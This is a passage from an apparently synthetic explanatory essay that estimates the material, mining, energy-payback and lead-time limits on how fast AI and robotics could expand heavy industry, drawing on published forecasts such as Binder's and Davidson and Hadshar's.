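# How fast advanced AI and nanotechnology could transform resource-intensive industries: the physical and economic limits

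## The question, and the quantities needed to answer it

Resource-intensive industries depend mainly on large flows of materials and energy and on long-lived plant: mining, metals, cement, chemicals, power generation, construction and heavy manufacturing. Artificial intelligence (AI), combined with robots, might speed them up by taking over work that now needs people. Molecular manufacturing, a proposed form of nanotechnology in which machines would build products by placing atoms or molecules precisely, might do so by replacing much of the plant itself. How fast either technology could change these industries depends on the materials, energy, machines, building sites, money and time that the change would require.

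In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) expect decades to pass before growth accelerates much. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, they project growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075. Binder (2026) calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about every year. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) start from a similar pace but think doublings could eventually take days or weeks. These answers rest on different assumptions, chiefly about when, if ever, machines can do every task in production and how much production techniques improve along the way.

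### How large the sectors are

No official statistic covers exactly this group of industries. The nearest is the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate in *Gaining an Edge* (2025) that industry as a whole produces 21% of world GDP, or over $20 trillion. Lighter industries such as electronics, cars, textiles and food account for over half of that value and use about a quarter of industry's energy. Chemicals, metals, paper, refining and cement therefore produce at most roughly a tenth of world GDP and use about three-quarters of industry's energy. End users worldwide consumed over 450 exajoules in 2024, nearly 40% of it in industry, according to the IEA's *How and where is energy used?*. The heavy industries' share of the world total is therefore about 30%, and much of that energy goes into heat above 500°C. Energy makes up 30–50% of heavy industry's costs, based on figures in Mission Possible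 Partnership's *Heavy industry could grow global output* (2026).

The imbalance is even greater by weight. The UN-hosted International Resource Panel reports in *Global Resources Outlook 2024* (2024) that the world's yearly extraction of materials, including crops and timber, has grown since 1970 from 30 billion tonnes to 106 billion, or 39 kilograms per person per day. Steelmakers produced 1.85 billion tonnes of crude steel in 2025, according to worldsteel's *Energy use in the steel industry*, and cement makers produced 3.8 billion tonnes, according to a trade-association figure cited in S&P Global's *Cement industry must innovate faster to tackle climate pressures* (2026).

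Energi Media, a news outlet, reports an IEA estimate that producers of fossil fuels and critical minerals removed more than 115 billion tonnes from the ground in a single year. That is more than the Resource Panel's total for all materials, so the two bodies cannot be counting the same thing. The IEA's figure includes the rock and water that miners move to get the product, about seven tonnes for each tonne of coal, and only about 17 billion of the 115 billion tonnes became energy products. Anyone projecting a tenfold increase in material use has to decide first whether waste rock increases with it.

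Mining is a small part of the economy by value. US mines produced $112 billion of nonfuel minerals in 2025, while the industries that rely on minerals produced $4.09 trillion, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026). That is about $36 of output in those industries for each dollar of minerals mined in the US, though some of that output was made with imported minerals. Binder concludes that because mining is only about 1% of output, even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth.

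Hulten's theorem formalizes that reasoning. It estimates the GDP lost to a disruption by multiplying the disruption's size by the affected industry's sales as a share of GDP. If energy sales are 2% of GDP and energy producers become 10% less efficient, GDP falls by about 0.2%. This works only for small shocks, as David Baqaee explains in NBER's *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, because it assumes that the industry's share of GDP stays constant. When supply falls a long way, buyers who cannot do without the product bid up its price, and that share rises. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2017) estimates that the 1970s oil shocks reduced world GDP by 2.4% when this effect is included, compared with 0.7% when it is not.

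Binder's argument still holds if ore triples in price but arrives on time, because an economy that spent 1% of its output on mining would then spend 3%, which is tolerable. It fails if ore is unavailable at any price for several years because nobody has dug the mine, however small mining's share of output was. Cost shares measure what an input costs at present volumes, but rapid growth would involve very different volumes.

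### Stocks, flows and the time between them

A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the number of furnaces in a country. A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as tonnes of steel per year. Davidson and Hadshar compare the two for US manufacturing, which in 2022 used physical capital worth $5.4 trillion to add value of $2.6 trillion (they write "billion" in their note, evidently by mistake). Dividing the stock by the yearly flow gives about two years, which is how long manufacturing would take to produce new plant worth as much as its existing capital if it made nothing else. Calculations about an economy that reproduces itself start from this time.

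The distinction also helps compare forecasts. Jones and Tonetti project GDP, a flow measured in money. Binder projects physical output and does not convert it into GDP, arguing that prices would collapse once machines make everything. Davidson and Hadshar mostly count robots, which are a stock. The number of robots could double in a year from a small base while steel output barely changed.

A growth rate is easier to judge as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. At a continuous growth rate *g*, the doubling time is 0.69 divided by *g*, because the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69. World mining output rose from 11.3 billion tonnes in 2000 to 19.4 billion in 2024, according to the Austrian Finance Ministry's *World Mining Data 2026* (2026). The natural logarithm of the ratio between those figures is 0.54, which over 24 years gives a growth rate of 0.0225 a year and a doubling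 time of about 31 years. Statisticians usually quote growth from one year to the next (*r*), for which *g* is the natural logarithm of 1 + *r*. The two rates are nearly equal when *r* is 2%, but when *r* is 100%, *g* is only 0.69 and the doubling time is one year.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source of the growth figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for base metals, recent years | about 1% | 70 years | IEA |
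| World final energy use, 2019–2024 | 1.1% | 60 years | calculated from IEA |
| World mining output, 2000–2024 | 2.3% | 31 years | calculated from Austrian Finance Ministry |
| Demand for key energy minerals, recent years | close to 10% | 7 years | IEA |
| Demand for lithium, last two years | about 25% | 3 years | IEA |
| Demand for batteries, 2025 | over 35% | just over 2 years | IEA |
| Output of a fully automated economy (a calculation) | about 100% | 1 year | Binder |

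Some products do double quickly, but these are in the lower rows and started small. The bulk flows in the upper rows would have to double at least thirty times as fast as they do now to match Binder's figure.

Lead time is the time from the decision to obtain something to its first use. Davidson and Hadshar put it at one to two years for a new factory. Lead time matters more when everything around it grows faster. If a power system doubles every year and a transformer takes three years to arrive, the operator must order today for a system eight times the present size. At 2% growth a year, the operator would order for a system 6% larger, and a wrong guess would matter little.

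The capital stock, meaning the existing machines, buildings and infrastructure, also takes time to wear out. Jones and Tonetti assume that 5% of it does so each year. The doubling formula also works for halving, so half of the old plant disappears in nearly 14 years (0.69 divided by 0.05). Even a perfect new process would therefore take about 14 years to reach half of the industry if companies installed it only when old plant wore out. Owners can scrap plant sooner, but Global Energy Monitor's *Heavy Industry* finds no retirement plans at 89% of the facilities that run coal-based blast furnaces. Rapid growth also speeds the changeover, because a sector that doubles in size is half new even if nobody scraps anything.

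### Why the binding constraint moves

The binding constraint is the limit that sets the pace at a given moment, so relaxing any other limit changes little. For cement, that limit is demand. Producers worldwide have had excess capacity for years. The United States made about 82 million tonnes of portland and blended cement in 2025, and Hatfield (2026), in *Cement*, reports that some plants there were closed or idle and others were underused. Robots that could build a kiln in a week would therefore add almost no cement output until a construction boom filled the existing kilns.

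Removing one limit of this sort can expose another. Suppose a steel region has enough workers to produce 100 units a year, enough furnaces for 110, enough electricity for 130 and enough ore for 150. It can produce only 100 units, the smallest of the four. The region starts four projects on the same day. Robots replace the workers after one year, furnace capacity doubles after two, the power supply doubles after four and the mine's capacity doubles after ten.

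| Year | Workers allow | Furnaces allow | Electricity allows | Ore allows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 | 130 | 150 | 100 |
| 1 | no limit | 110 | 130 | 150 | 110 |
| 2 | no limit | 220 | 130 | 150 | 130 |
| 4 | no limit | 220 | 260 | 150 | 150 |
| 10 | no limit | 220 | 260 | 300 | 220 |

Full automation of labour, the most dramatic of the four changes, raises output by 10%. Doubling the furnaces adds 110 units of capacity but only 20 units of output. Relaxing one limit raises output only until it reaches the next, so a forecaster who looked only at the first row would wrongly conclude that labour was the only constraint. Output doubles only when the slowest project is finished.

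Real industries are more flexible than this. A steelmaker short of ore can melt scrap, and a builder short of steel can design with less of it. We therefore also need to estimate how easily one input can replace another, which Jones and Tonetti assume is hard in their "weak links" model. Writers who otherwise disagree accept that the limiting input can change over time. Binder calls labour the critical constraint on physical production so far, because nobody can manufacture workers. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects human-level robots around 2030 and attributes nearly all of his disagreement with Jones to that date. He still expects limits on growth afterwards, mostly in things like energy.

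### Physics, technique and choice

Limits also differ in what it would take to shift them, and no invention can remove those that follow from physics. Sunlight reaches the Earth at a rate of about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts, and Davidson and Hadshar point out that a civilisation releasing much more energy than that would make the planet uninhabitable. Final energy use now averages about 1.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts. If industry could capture 5% of the sunlight, the share Davidson and Hadshar assume for running robots, energy use could grow about 700-fold, or nine and a half doublings. Reaching that ceiling would take more than five centuries at the pace of the last five years, but less than ten years if energy use doubled every year. A forecast of explosive growth should therefore include the hard physical limits that an ordinary forecast can safely ignore.

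Most limits that engineers face come from today's techniques, such as the temperature at which a process runs, the waste rock produced per tonne of metal, or the months it takes to build a plant. Research and investment relax these limits, though so far slowly. According to *Gaining an Edge*, industry worldwide now gets 20% more value from a given amount of energy than in 2000, an improvement of just under 1% a year, and since 2019 the pace has dropped to about 0.2% a year. Binder's calculation deliberately holds techniques fixed at American production methods of 2017. Companies designed those methods around human workers, so he considers the result conservative.

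The remaining limits come from institutions (permits, property rights, and trade rules) and from how much of its output a society chooses to consume. By Binder's account, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. He calculates that an automated economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested half of its output, and in about a year if it reinvested nearly everything. He expects regulation to slow automation without stopping it, since the profits would go to whichever state allowed the robots. This argument concerns whether the growth eventually happens, but it is little help in predicting the year in which a particular mine or power line gets its permit, which a dated estimate requires.

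A single delay often combines all of these. A factory normally takes one to two years to build, but Davidson and Hadshar note that very ambitious projects have finished in under one, so the usual time is not a physical limit. A useful test is what would have to change for the delay to shrink. Treating a permit queue as a physical limit makes a forecast too slow, and assuming that an unproven process is available makes it too fast.

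### The order of work

An estimate starts with materials, because everything that gets built is made of them and one missing mine can delay the whole build-out. Energy is next, because turning ore and limestone into metal and cement requires it. Material and energy needs can then be used to calculate how fast machines could build more machines. Adding the often omitted delays from building sites, equipment queues, grid connections and permits gives a physical speed limit. The next questions are whether anyone would pay for growth at that speed, which unautomated tasks would slow it, and whether any industry has come near it in the past. The value of shortening a step depends on whether that step was the slow one, so it makes sense to estimate how much time AI saves at each step, and what molecular manufacturing would change if it worked, only after answering these questions, and to estimate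 dates last.

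## Counting the materials and the years it takes to mine them

A bill of materials lists how much of each material one unit of a product contains. Multiplying those amounts by the number of units planned gives the tonnage of each material needed to build them.

Copper for solar power is a good example. In a later essay in the same series, Binder lists the parts of a minimal solar power system, designed for fast production and one year of service. Each square metre of panel needs about 24 grams of copper, nearly all of it in the cables that collect the current and the converters that raise its voltage. The panel delivers 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so it needs 0.59 grams of copper per watt. Because energy is lost in batteries and along 1,000 km of power line, the builder must install about 50% more panels for each watt that reaches a user, which raises the copper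 to 0.88 grams per watt delivered. A system that delivers 100 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts) therefore contains about 88 million tonnes. Binder puts world power use today at 18 TW, evidently a broader measure than the 14 TW of final energy use, so 100 TW is roughly a fivefold increase.

### Reserves first, then yearly output

Reserves are deposits that miners could work profitably today, while resources also include known or inferred deposits that are not yet profitable to mine. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), the US Geological Survey's yearly summary, puts world copper reserves at 980 million tonnes. Identified resources contain 1.5 billion tonnes, and undiscovered deposits may hold another 3.5 billion. The solar power system would use 9% of the reserves.

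Reserve figures depend on prices, techniques and accounting rules. Flanagan lists Australia's copper reserves as 100 million tonnes, but only 27 million of those meet the standard of the country's Joint Ore Reserves Committee. A build-out can therefore need more metal than current reserves contain without exhausting what is in the ground, but supplying it will require higher prices or new discoveries.

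Binder's table of elements allows the same check for the rest of the design. The last column below shows reserves divided by the amount needed per terawatt.

| Element | Needed for 100 TW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Power at which reserves run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | at most 0.19 | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 26 | 140 | 540 TW |
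| Copper | 88 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Lead | 6.1 | 95 | 1,600 TW |
| Iron | 2,750 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |
| Zinc | 2.1 | 240 | 11,000 TW |

Solar panels on all the world's land would deliver about 6,000 TW. Binder names caesium, iodine and tin as the first elements to run short but omits nickel, which runs short at nearly the same point as tin. He writes that copper would become a limit only once panels covered most of the land, which is true only if the undiscovered deposits exist and miners can work them.

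Yearly output is a much tighter limit. The world's mines produced 23 million tonnes of copper in 2025, so 88 million tonnes is 3.8 years of output, with nothing left for motors, buildings or existing power grids. If solar builders could outbid other users for a tenth of the copper each year, they would need 38 years. Nickel is tighter still. Binder puts current production at 3.7 million tonnes a year, so 26 million tonnes is seven years of output.

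Suppose builders added solar capacity equal to today's world power use in one year and twice as much the next. The first year would take 16 million tonnes of copper, or 70% of what mines produce in a year. The second would take 32 million tonnes, more than a full year's production. The two years together would use only 5% of copper reserves.

Ordinary solar farms need more copper than these figures assume. Binder keeps copper use low by cooling the converter windings with liquid, which allows thinner wire, and by sizing every part for one year of use instead of the usual 25. A design with ten times as much copper per watt would need 38 years of world copper output, or 90% of reserves.

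The rest of the economy needs copper too. According to Binder, nearly all the copper ever mined, roughly 800 million tonnes, is still in use. Doubling the world's stock of buildings, machines and infrastructure with present designs would therefore take about another 800 million tonnes, or 35 years of output at the present rate.

### What poorer ore costs

An ore's grade is the share of its weight that is metal. Dividing one by the grade gives the tonnes of ore a mine must dig and crush for each tonne of metal, not counting waste rock. Copper ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5% now, so the ore needed per tonne of copper has risen from about 50 tonnes to about 200. Miners generally take the best ore first, so faster growth would bring them to poorer ore sooner.

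Binder estimates how far ore grades would fall if the economy grew and its copper stock grew with it. He assumes that a mine's capital per tonne of metal rises in proportion to the ore it must process.

| Size of the economy | Grade of the poorest ore in use | Ore per tonne of copper | Mining capital per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 200 tonnes | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | 1.35 times |
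| 5 times | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 670 tonnes | 3.3 times |

Energy use also rises, sometimes faster than the amount of ore, because the copper in poor ore often sits in smaller grains and the mill has to grind the rock more finely to free them. According to Binder, grades at Chilean copper mines fell by a quarter in the ten years to 2013, while the mines' energy use rose by 46%. If copper output had stayed the same, the extra ore would explain an increase of about a third. Smelting is largely unaffected because the mill produces much the same concentrate from any grade of ore.

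The ore grade in the last row of the table is close to a geological boundary. Down to about 0.1%, copper forms separate mineral grains that a mill can float off from the rest of the rock. Below that, copper atoms are held inside ordinary silicate minerals, and extracting them requires breaking down the rock chemically, which takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Geologists think nickel, zinc, tin, lead, gold and silver have similar boundaries. Iron and aluminium have none because they are common in the crust at every grade.

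Binder concludes that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining would need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the economy's first several doublings, and iron mining about 1.5 times. He applies these multipliers in his model of an automated economy, which tracks what each industry buys from every other. The maximum growth rate falls only from 0.79 to 0.77 a year, so the economy doubles in 10.8 months instead of 10.6. The effect is small because mining supplies only about 4% of what goes into new capital, and a fast-growing economy mostly needs steel, whose ore stays plentiful. Binder thinks even this overstates the slowdown, since manufacturers would use less of whatever became expensive.

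Actual costs have risen faster than falling ore grades alone would suggest. Mining.com's *Acid test* (2026) reports, from IEA figures, that average copper grades have fallen 40% since 1991. But the capital needed to expand an existing copper mine has risen 65% since 2020 alone, more than Binder expects from a doubling of the whole economy. An economy that spends so little on mining could still afford several times the cost. A more serious weakness of the model is how quickly it lets new capacity arrive, because Binder's headline growth rates assume an average lag of six months for structures and mines take far longer.

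### From discovery to production

A new mine starts with a discovery, followed by years of drilling to find out how much ore there is and how rich it is. Engineers then do a feasibility study to see whether a mine would be profitable, and the company looks for finance and permits before it decides to build. In *Mine development times*, Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan (2024) timed these stages for 127 mines that opened between 2002 and 2023. The US mining industry's association, which wants faster permits, supported the study but supplied no data.

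| Metal (number of mines) | Discovery, exploration and studies | Wait for a construction decision | Construction to startup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold (70) | 11.9 years | 1.2 | 2.1 | 15.2 |
| Copper (34) | 12.4 years | 1.4 | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| Nickel (13) | 11.0 years | 2.6 | 3.9 | 17.5 |
| Zinc (9) | 11.4 years | 2.1 | 2.2 | 15.8 |
| All mines (127) | 11.9 years | 1.5 | 2.3 | 15.7 |

A later S&P Global breakdown, repeated by the investor site Crux Investor, is almost the same at 12.3, 1.7 and 2.3 years. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026), also for S&P Global, gives the newest total, an average of 16 years across 232 projects. The 203 mines already operating averaged 14 years, and the 29 still in development are expected to take nearly 30. The IEA's figure is about 17 years. An earlier IEA average of almost 17 years came from only 35 projects, according to the Mining Association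 of Canada's *2023 Report* (2023).

Lead times seem to be lengthening, though probably by less than Manalo's *From 6 years to 18 years* (2025) suggests. It reports 17.8 years for mines that opened in 2020–2024, nearly three times the figure for the 1990s. But Manalo's 2026 sample includes only mines discovered since 1990, so any that opened in the 1990s took nine years at most. If the 2025 comparison has the same cutoff, it leaves out every 1990s mine that took longer. Manalo (2024) is the better guide to the trend because it compares later periods, for which the sample goes back to discoveries in the 1980s. It finds a rise from 12.7 years for mines opened in 2005–2009 to 17.9 for those opened in 2020–2023.

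Much of the time it takes to open a mine is spent waiting. The Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines took 29 years, including 12 after its feasibility study, when the project changed owners and struggled to raise money (Manalo, 2023). Projects in Manalo's sample took between six and 32 years. Permits take seven to ten years in the United States and about two in Canada and Australia. Prospectors found the Resolution copper deposit in Arizona in 1995, but it may not produce until the mid-2030s, after disputes over land that Native American tribes hold sacred.

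The construction stage is therefore a better measure than the average lead time of how fast a determined builder could go, at least for a deposit that someone has already drilled and studied. If output doubled every year, an economy would grow about fivefold during the 2.4 years it takes to build a copper mine, and about 65,000-fold during the 16 years from discovery to production. The first doublings would have to rely on deposits that geologists already know about. New discoveries are adding to these slowly. Only 5% of the copper deposits found in the past 35 years were discovered in the last decade, although investors are now backing AI tools for exploration.

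The copper industry expects to struggle even with far slower growth in demand. S&P Global projects that demand will rise from 28.4 million tonnes in 2025 to about 42 million in 2040, a doubling time of 27 years, and that supply could fall 10 million tonnes short. The IEA expects mines to supply 25% less than required in 2035. These forecasts compare projected demand with the mines now planned. In practice, the price would rise until some buyers went without or more projects went ahead, which would close the gap. A separate forecast from S&P Global (2025) has the 2035 deficit in copper concentrate disappearing if every potential project reached production, which it considers highly unlikely.

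### By-products, refineries and acid

Cobalt is mined almost entirely as a by-product of copper and nickel. Reserves of 11 million tonnes would last 38 years at the present output of about 290,000 tonnes a year. A higher cobalt price does little to speed up copper mining, because copper mines earn most of their money from copper. Unless refiners recover more cobalt from the same ore, its supply can grow only as fast as copper and nickel mining. According to the IEA, many of the minor metals that electronics and defence firms need are also by-products, recovered at copper, zinc and lead smelters.

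Rare earth elements pose a related problem because they occur together in fixed proportions. Magnets that must work at high temperatures need dysprosium, and Binder estimates that producing one tonne of it requires processing 50 to 100 tonnes of mixed rare earths. A rich, fast-growing economy could do that and discard the rest, so cost and volume are more of an obstacle than geology.

Refining is concentrated in fewer countries than mining. In 2025 the leading refining country for each key energy mineral, excluding rare earths, had an average share of 72%. For most of these minerals that country is China, which also has half of the world's copper smelting capacity, up from around 15% in 2005. Smelting does not currently limit copper supply, because smelters have so much spare capacity that they agreed to a benchmark fee of zero for processing concentrate in 2026. Those outside China run at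 less than 70% of capacity. By contrast, when the Chinese government restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025, some carmakers outside China had to cut production or stop it temporarily. A new refinery outside the leading country would cost between 20% and more than 150% extra.

A bill of materials should also include what the process uses up, because an estimate based on copper reserves, for example, would not show the risk of a sulphuric acid shortage. More than 15% of newly mined copper comes from plants that use the acid to dissolve it out of the ore. Producers make the acid from sulphur, and half of the world's seaborne sulphur trade went through the Strait of Hormuz until the strait effectively closed in February 2026. China then banned acid exports from May. *Acid test* reports that some copper producers were down to 30 to 60 days of stock.

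### Substitutes and scrap

Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. It conducts 61% as well as copper for the same cross-section, so an aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current. The cable still weighs half as much, because aluminium has less than a third of copper's density. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are roughly 1.3 times larger and heavier. Flanagan also lists optical fibre as a substitute in telecommunications and plastic in water pipes. Aluminium ore is abundant, and Binder argues that this limits how much copper scarcity can cost.

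Smelting capacity and electricity limit how far aluminium can replace copper. Binder's solar design uses aluminium for its long-distance lines, at 2.9 kilograms per kilowatt over 1,000 km. For 100 TW, the lines would need 290 million tonnes, more than three times the weight of the copper, although his table of potentially scarce elements omits aluminium. Smelting takes about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne, so the lines alone would require about 16 exajoules, or 3.5% of the world's annual final energy consumption. Replacing more copper with aluminium would reduce demand for mined copper but increase electricity use. Buyers may also be slow to switch, because copper accounts for only 10–15% of the price of transformers and power cables, according to the IEA. If the copper price doubled, these products would become only 10–15% more expensive.

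The scarcest elements in the solar design differ in how easily they can be replaced. Only the layer that absorbs light needs caesium, and Binder thinks designs without it should be possible, though he does not present one. Iodine can be extracted from seawater, which holds thousands of times more than present reserves, but at a higher cost. He offers no alternative to tin, but it does not run short until far beyond 100 TW. Iridium limits one type of electrolyser, a machine that splits water to make hydrogen. That type needs about 400 kilograms of iridium per gigawatt, and the world produces seven or eight tonnes a year, enough for at most 20 gigawatts of new electrolysers annually even if nobody else used any. Alkaline electrolysers need no iridium, so counting only the first type would underestimate how many electrolysers could be built.

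Recycling can meet a smaller share of material demand the faster an economy grows. Today's scrap comes from goods made one product lifetime ago, when production was smaller. If a product lasts *L* years and its production doubles every *T* years, perfect recycling can supply only 2<sup>−*L*/*T*</sup> of the material needed now. For goods that last 25 years, that share would be about half if production grew at the pace S&P Global projects for copper, and one part in 33 million if production doubled every year.

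Actual recycling is far from perfect. The IEA expects recycling rates for key energy minerals to rise from around 10% to nearly 20% by 2040. In the United States, scrap provides about 30% of the copper supply, but most of that scrap is factory offcuts. Worn-out products yielded only 160,000 tonnes in 2025, or 7% of consumption. S&P Global's *Copper supply gap to widen 24% by 2040 as electrification accelerates* (2026) forecasts the 10-million-tonne shortfall even with scrap doubling to 10 million tonnes.

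Short-lived designs change this calculation. If Binder's solar power system doubled every year and every part lasted one year, last year's equipment could supply half of this year's copper. But even without further growth, keeping 100 TW running would then require collecting and reprocessing 88 million tonnes of copper a year, nearly nine times the scrap that S&P Global expects in 2040. Wiring that outlasted the panels would reduce the amount to recycle each year but require more copper at the start.

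Binder's survey of metals gives no estimate for gold or silver. A reader of his first essay objected that gold is fairly important in electronics and that, by a quick calculation, producing today's quantities of both metals from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. This is an extreme case, because miners would work through ever poorer ores before turning to ordinary rock, and the reader accepts that users would economise as prices rose. Electronics makers could also buy and melt down jewellery and bars, which hold much of the gold ever mined. That stock would cover the early doublings of the economy but wouldn't grow with it. Later doublings would depend on how little gold a circuit can use, which can't be estimated with Binder's model because it assumes fixed techniques.

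## Finding how fast an energy supply can grow

Power stations take energy to build, so the energy a supply can provide for new construction limits how fast it can grow. To calculate that limit, we start with the energy needed to make each material. Combining this with the amount of each material in a power system gives the energy needed to build the system, which we can compare with the power it delivers.

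### The energy in a material

Iron ore is iron bound to oxygen, and any process that separates the two needs at least a certain amount of energy. Chemists call this thermodynamic minimum the Gibbs free energy of synthesis and can calculate it from standard tables. A material's embodied energy is the energy industry actually uses to turn raw material into the finished product. Binder uses these figures, in megajoules (MJ, million joules), for some of the main materials in his solar power system.

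| Material | Embodied energy today (MJ per kg) | Thermodynamic minimum (MJ per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Silicon for power electronics | 66 | 8 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |

The world's best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the minimum energy possible, and according to Binder that ratio has barely moved in decades of engineering effort. Better knowledge could at most halve the energy they need. Getting closer to the minimum usually takes more equipment, such as extra stages to recover heat, which itself takes energy to build. Savings can be hard to achieve even when the gap is wide. Titanium producers still use an energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

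Copper's minimum energy is below zero because its ore contains sulphur, which releases more energy when it turns into sulphuric acid than it takes to free the metal. Crushing the ore uses far more energy than the chemistry does, so most of the possible savings are in mining. Published figures for embodied energy also tend to exaggerate the gap between actual energy use and the minimum, because they count electricity as the fuel burned to generate it. A solar-powered factory avoids the energy lost in turning fuel into electricity.

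If every process used only its minimum energy, Binder's solar power system would take between a quarter and a third as much energy to build. Using less material can save much more.

### Payback time and the growth limit

The energy payback time of a power system is the time it needs to produce the energy it took to build. A panel that takes 100 MJ to build and yields 10 MJ a day has a payback time of ten days. Ten such panels yield 100 MJ a day, enough to make one more. If all that energy goes into new panels, the fleet grows by a tenth each day, and it could not grow faster even if labour, machines and land were free.

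The same reasoning applies to any power system. If building a unit takes energy *E* and the unit delivers power *P*, its output can build *P*/*E* new units per day. The payback time *T* is *E*/*P*, so the growth rate *g* cannot exceed 1/*T*. The doubling time is therefore at least 0.69*T*, or about seven days for this panel. If only half of the energy goes into building new units, doubling takes about 14 days.

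Binder applies this rule to a version of his model of an automated US economy in which electricity replaces every fuel and the power comes from solar farms like today's. The power sector takes 1.6 years to produce the electricity needed to replace its own plant, including what its suppliers use. Its growth rate therefore cannot exceed 0.64 a year, so it needs at least 13 months to double. Steelmakers could replace their plant with 19 days of steel output, and machine tool makers could replace theirs with 29 days of their own output, so energy is the binding constraint. The whole economy would grow more slowly than the power sector could, because it has to expand every other sector too.

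Binder's summary of published studies of working energy systems gives payback times of around a year, including for large silicon solar farms, so his 1.6 years is somewhat long but plausible. Such figures are directly comparable only if the studies count output the same way. Most studies credit a solar farm with the fuel that a power station would have burned to make the same electricity, which shortens the payback time. Binder counts only the electricity, because an all-electric economy has no such fuel to save.

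### A solar power system that lasts one year

Most of the material in a silicon panel helps it survive decades outdoors. If the number of panels doubled every few weeks, nearly all of them would be new, and most of that durability would be wasted. Binder therefore designs every part for only one year of use.

His panel is a plastic film that weighs 100 grams per square metre. Robots would unroll it on the ground and staple it down with steel staples. Two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly, replace the silicon. Each is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, enough to absorb about 99% of the light it can use. Making the panel, including its materials, takes 4.1 MJ per square metre. Plastic sheets account for about half of this energy, and thin layers of aluminium oxide, which keep out moisture, account for most of the rest. A sunny site receives about 200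 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night. The panel converts 25% of this to electricity under test conditions, but dust, heat and wiring reduce that output by a fifth, leaving 40 watts per square metre, or 3.5 MJ a day. At that rate, it takes 1.2 days to generate the energy needed to make the panel alone.

Copper cables carry the current 30 to 50 metres to a converter in the middle of each hectare. The cables add 0.5 MJ per square metre and the converter 1.4 MJ, raising the payback time to 1.7 days. Binder gives the converter silicon switches because crystals of silicon carbide, which an engineer today would choose, grow too slowly for such a fast build-out. Using silicon makes the magnetic core 2.7 times heavier.

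To supply power at night, Binder adds iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into metallic iron and release it by letting the iron rust. Iron ore takes almost no energy to produce, so the batteries' embodied energy is only 3.8 MJ per MJ of storage. Twelve hours of storage adds about 0.17 MJ of embodied energy per watt of supply. The batteries return only 55% of the energy they take in, so the builder also needs about a third more panels. Lithium-ion batteries return 85–90% but need roughly ten times as much material.

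Building the transmission line takes the most energy. Each kilometre of overhead line takes 0.44 MJ per kilowatt, mainly for the aluminium conductor and steel towers. At 1,000 km, the line takes more energy than the panels and batteries together. The table shows how the total grows with each addition. One watt yields 0.0864 MJ a day, so dividing the second column by 0.0864 gives the payback time in days.

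| System | Energy to build (MJ per watt delivered) | Payback time today | Payback time at the thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels, cables and converters | 0.15 | 1.7 days | 0.4 days |
| With batteries | 0.37 | 4.3 days | 1.2 days |
| With batteries and a 1,000 km line | 0.90 | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |
| With batteries and a 3,000 km line | 2.45 | 28.4 days | 9.9 days |

A 1,000 km line without batteries would have a longer payback time of 12.3 days. It would carry nothing at night and would need 2.5 times as much conductor to handle the midday peak.

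These figures also affect where to put the panels. If a factory gets half as much sunlight as a desert 1,000 km away, putting twice as many panels, cables and converters next to the factory would take about 0.57 MJ per watt, against 0.90 for bringing power from the desert. Local supply is therefore better when panels take so little energy to make, unless long overcast spells require much more storage.

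### Adding the factories and the delays

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the system to double in 7.2 days if building factories took no energy. In an ordinary economy, the energy used to build a factory is small compared with the energy used to make its goods over several decades. But in an economy growing at a rate *g*, the average machine is 1/*g* old. At a growth rate of 5% a day, that is 20 days, so each product accounts for a large share of the energy used to build the factory.

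Binder measures this with a breakeven time, which is how long a plant must run before the energy embodied in its products equals the energy that built it. An aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules (million MJ) to build and makes 810 tonnes a year, which embody 62 terajoules, so it breaks even in 16 days. A factory for silicon switches takes 151 days. Adding up all 36 production steps, each weighted by the energy it contributes, gives a payback time of 10.4 + 154*g* days, where *g* is the growth rate per day. Since growth cannot exceed one divided by the payback time, the fastest possible rate satisfies

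154*g*<sup>2</sup> + 10.4*g* = 1.

The solution is 0.054 a day. The payback time is then almost 19 days, and the doubling time is 13.

Delays lengthen the doubling time further. Energy used on a part that sits unfinished for one doubling time could have doubled in that time, so it counts twice. In general, energy used *t* days before the system starts working counts e<sup>*gt*</sup> times, where *g* is the exponential growth rate per day. Processing the materials causes an average delay of only 2.4 days, and much of that is waiting for the next sunrise after the panels are in place. Most of the factories would take two to three weeks to build. Aluminium cells and porcelain kilns would take up to five weeks, because their linings crack if they heat up too quickly. With these delays, the doubling time is about 16 days.

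Binder's calculation assumes plentiful robots and factories built side by side, with no queues for equipment or permits. He finds that the doubling time stays within about a month even if materials spend up to 12 days in transit at every link in the supply chain.

### What is unproven

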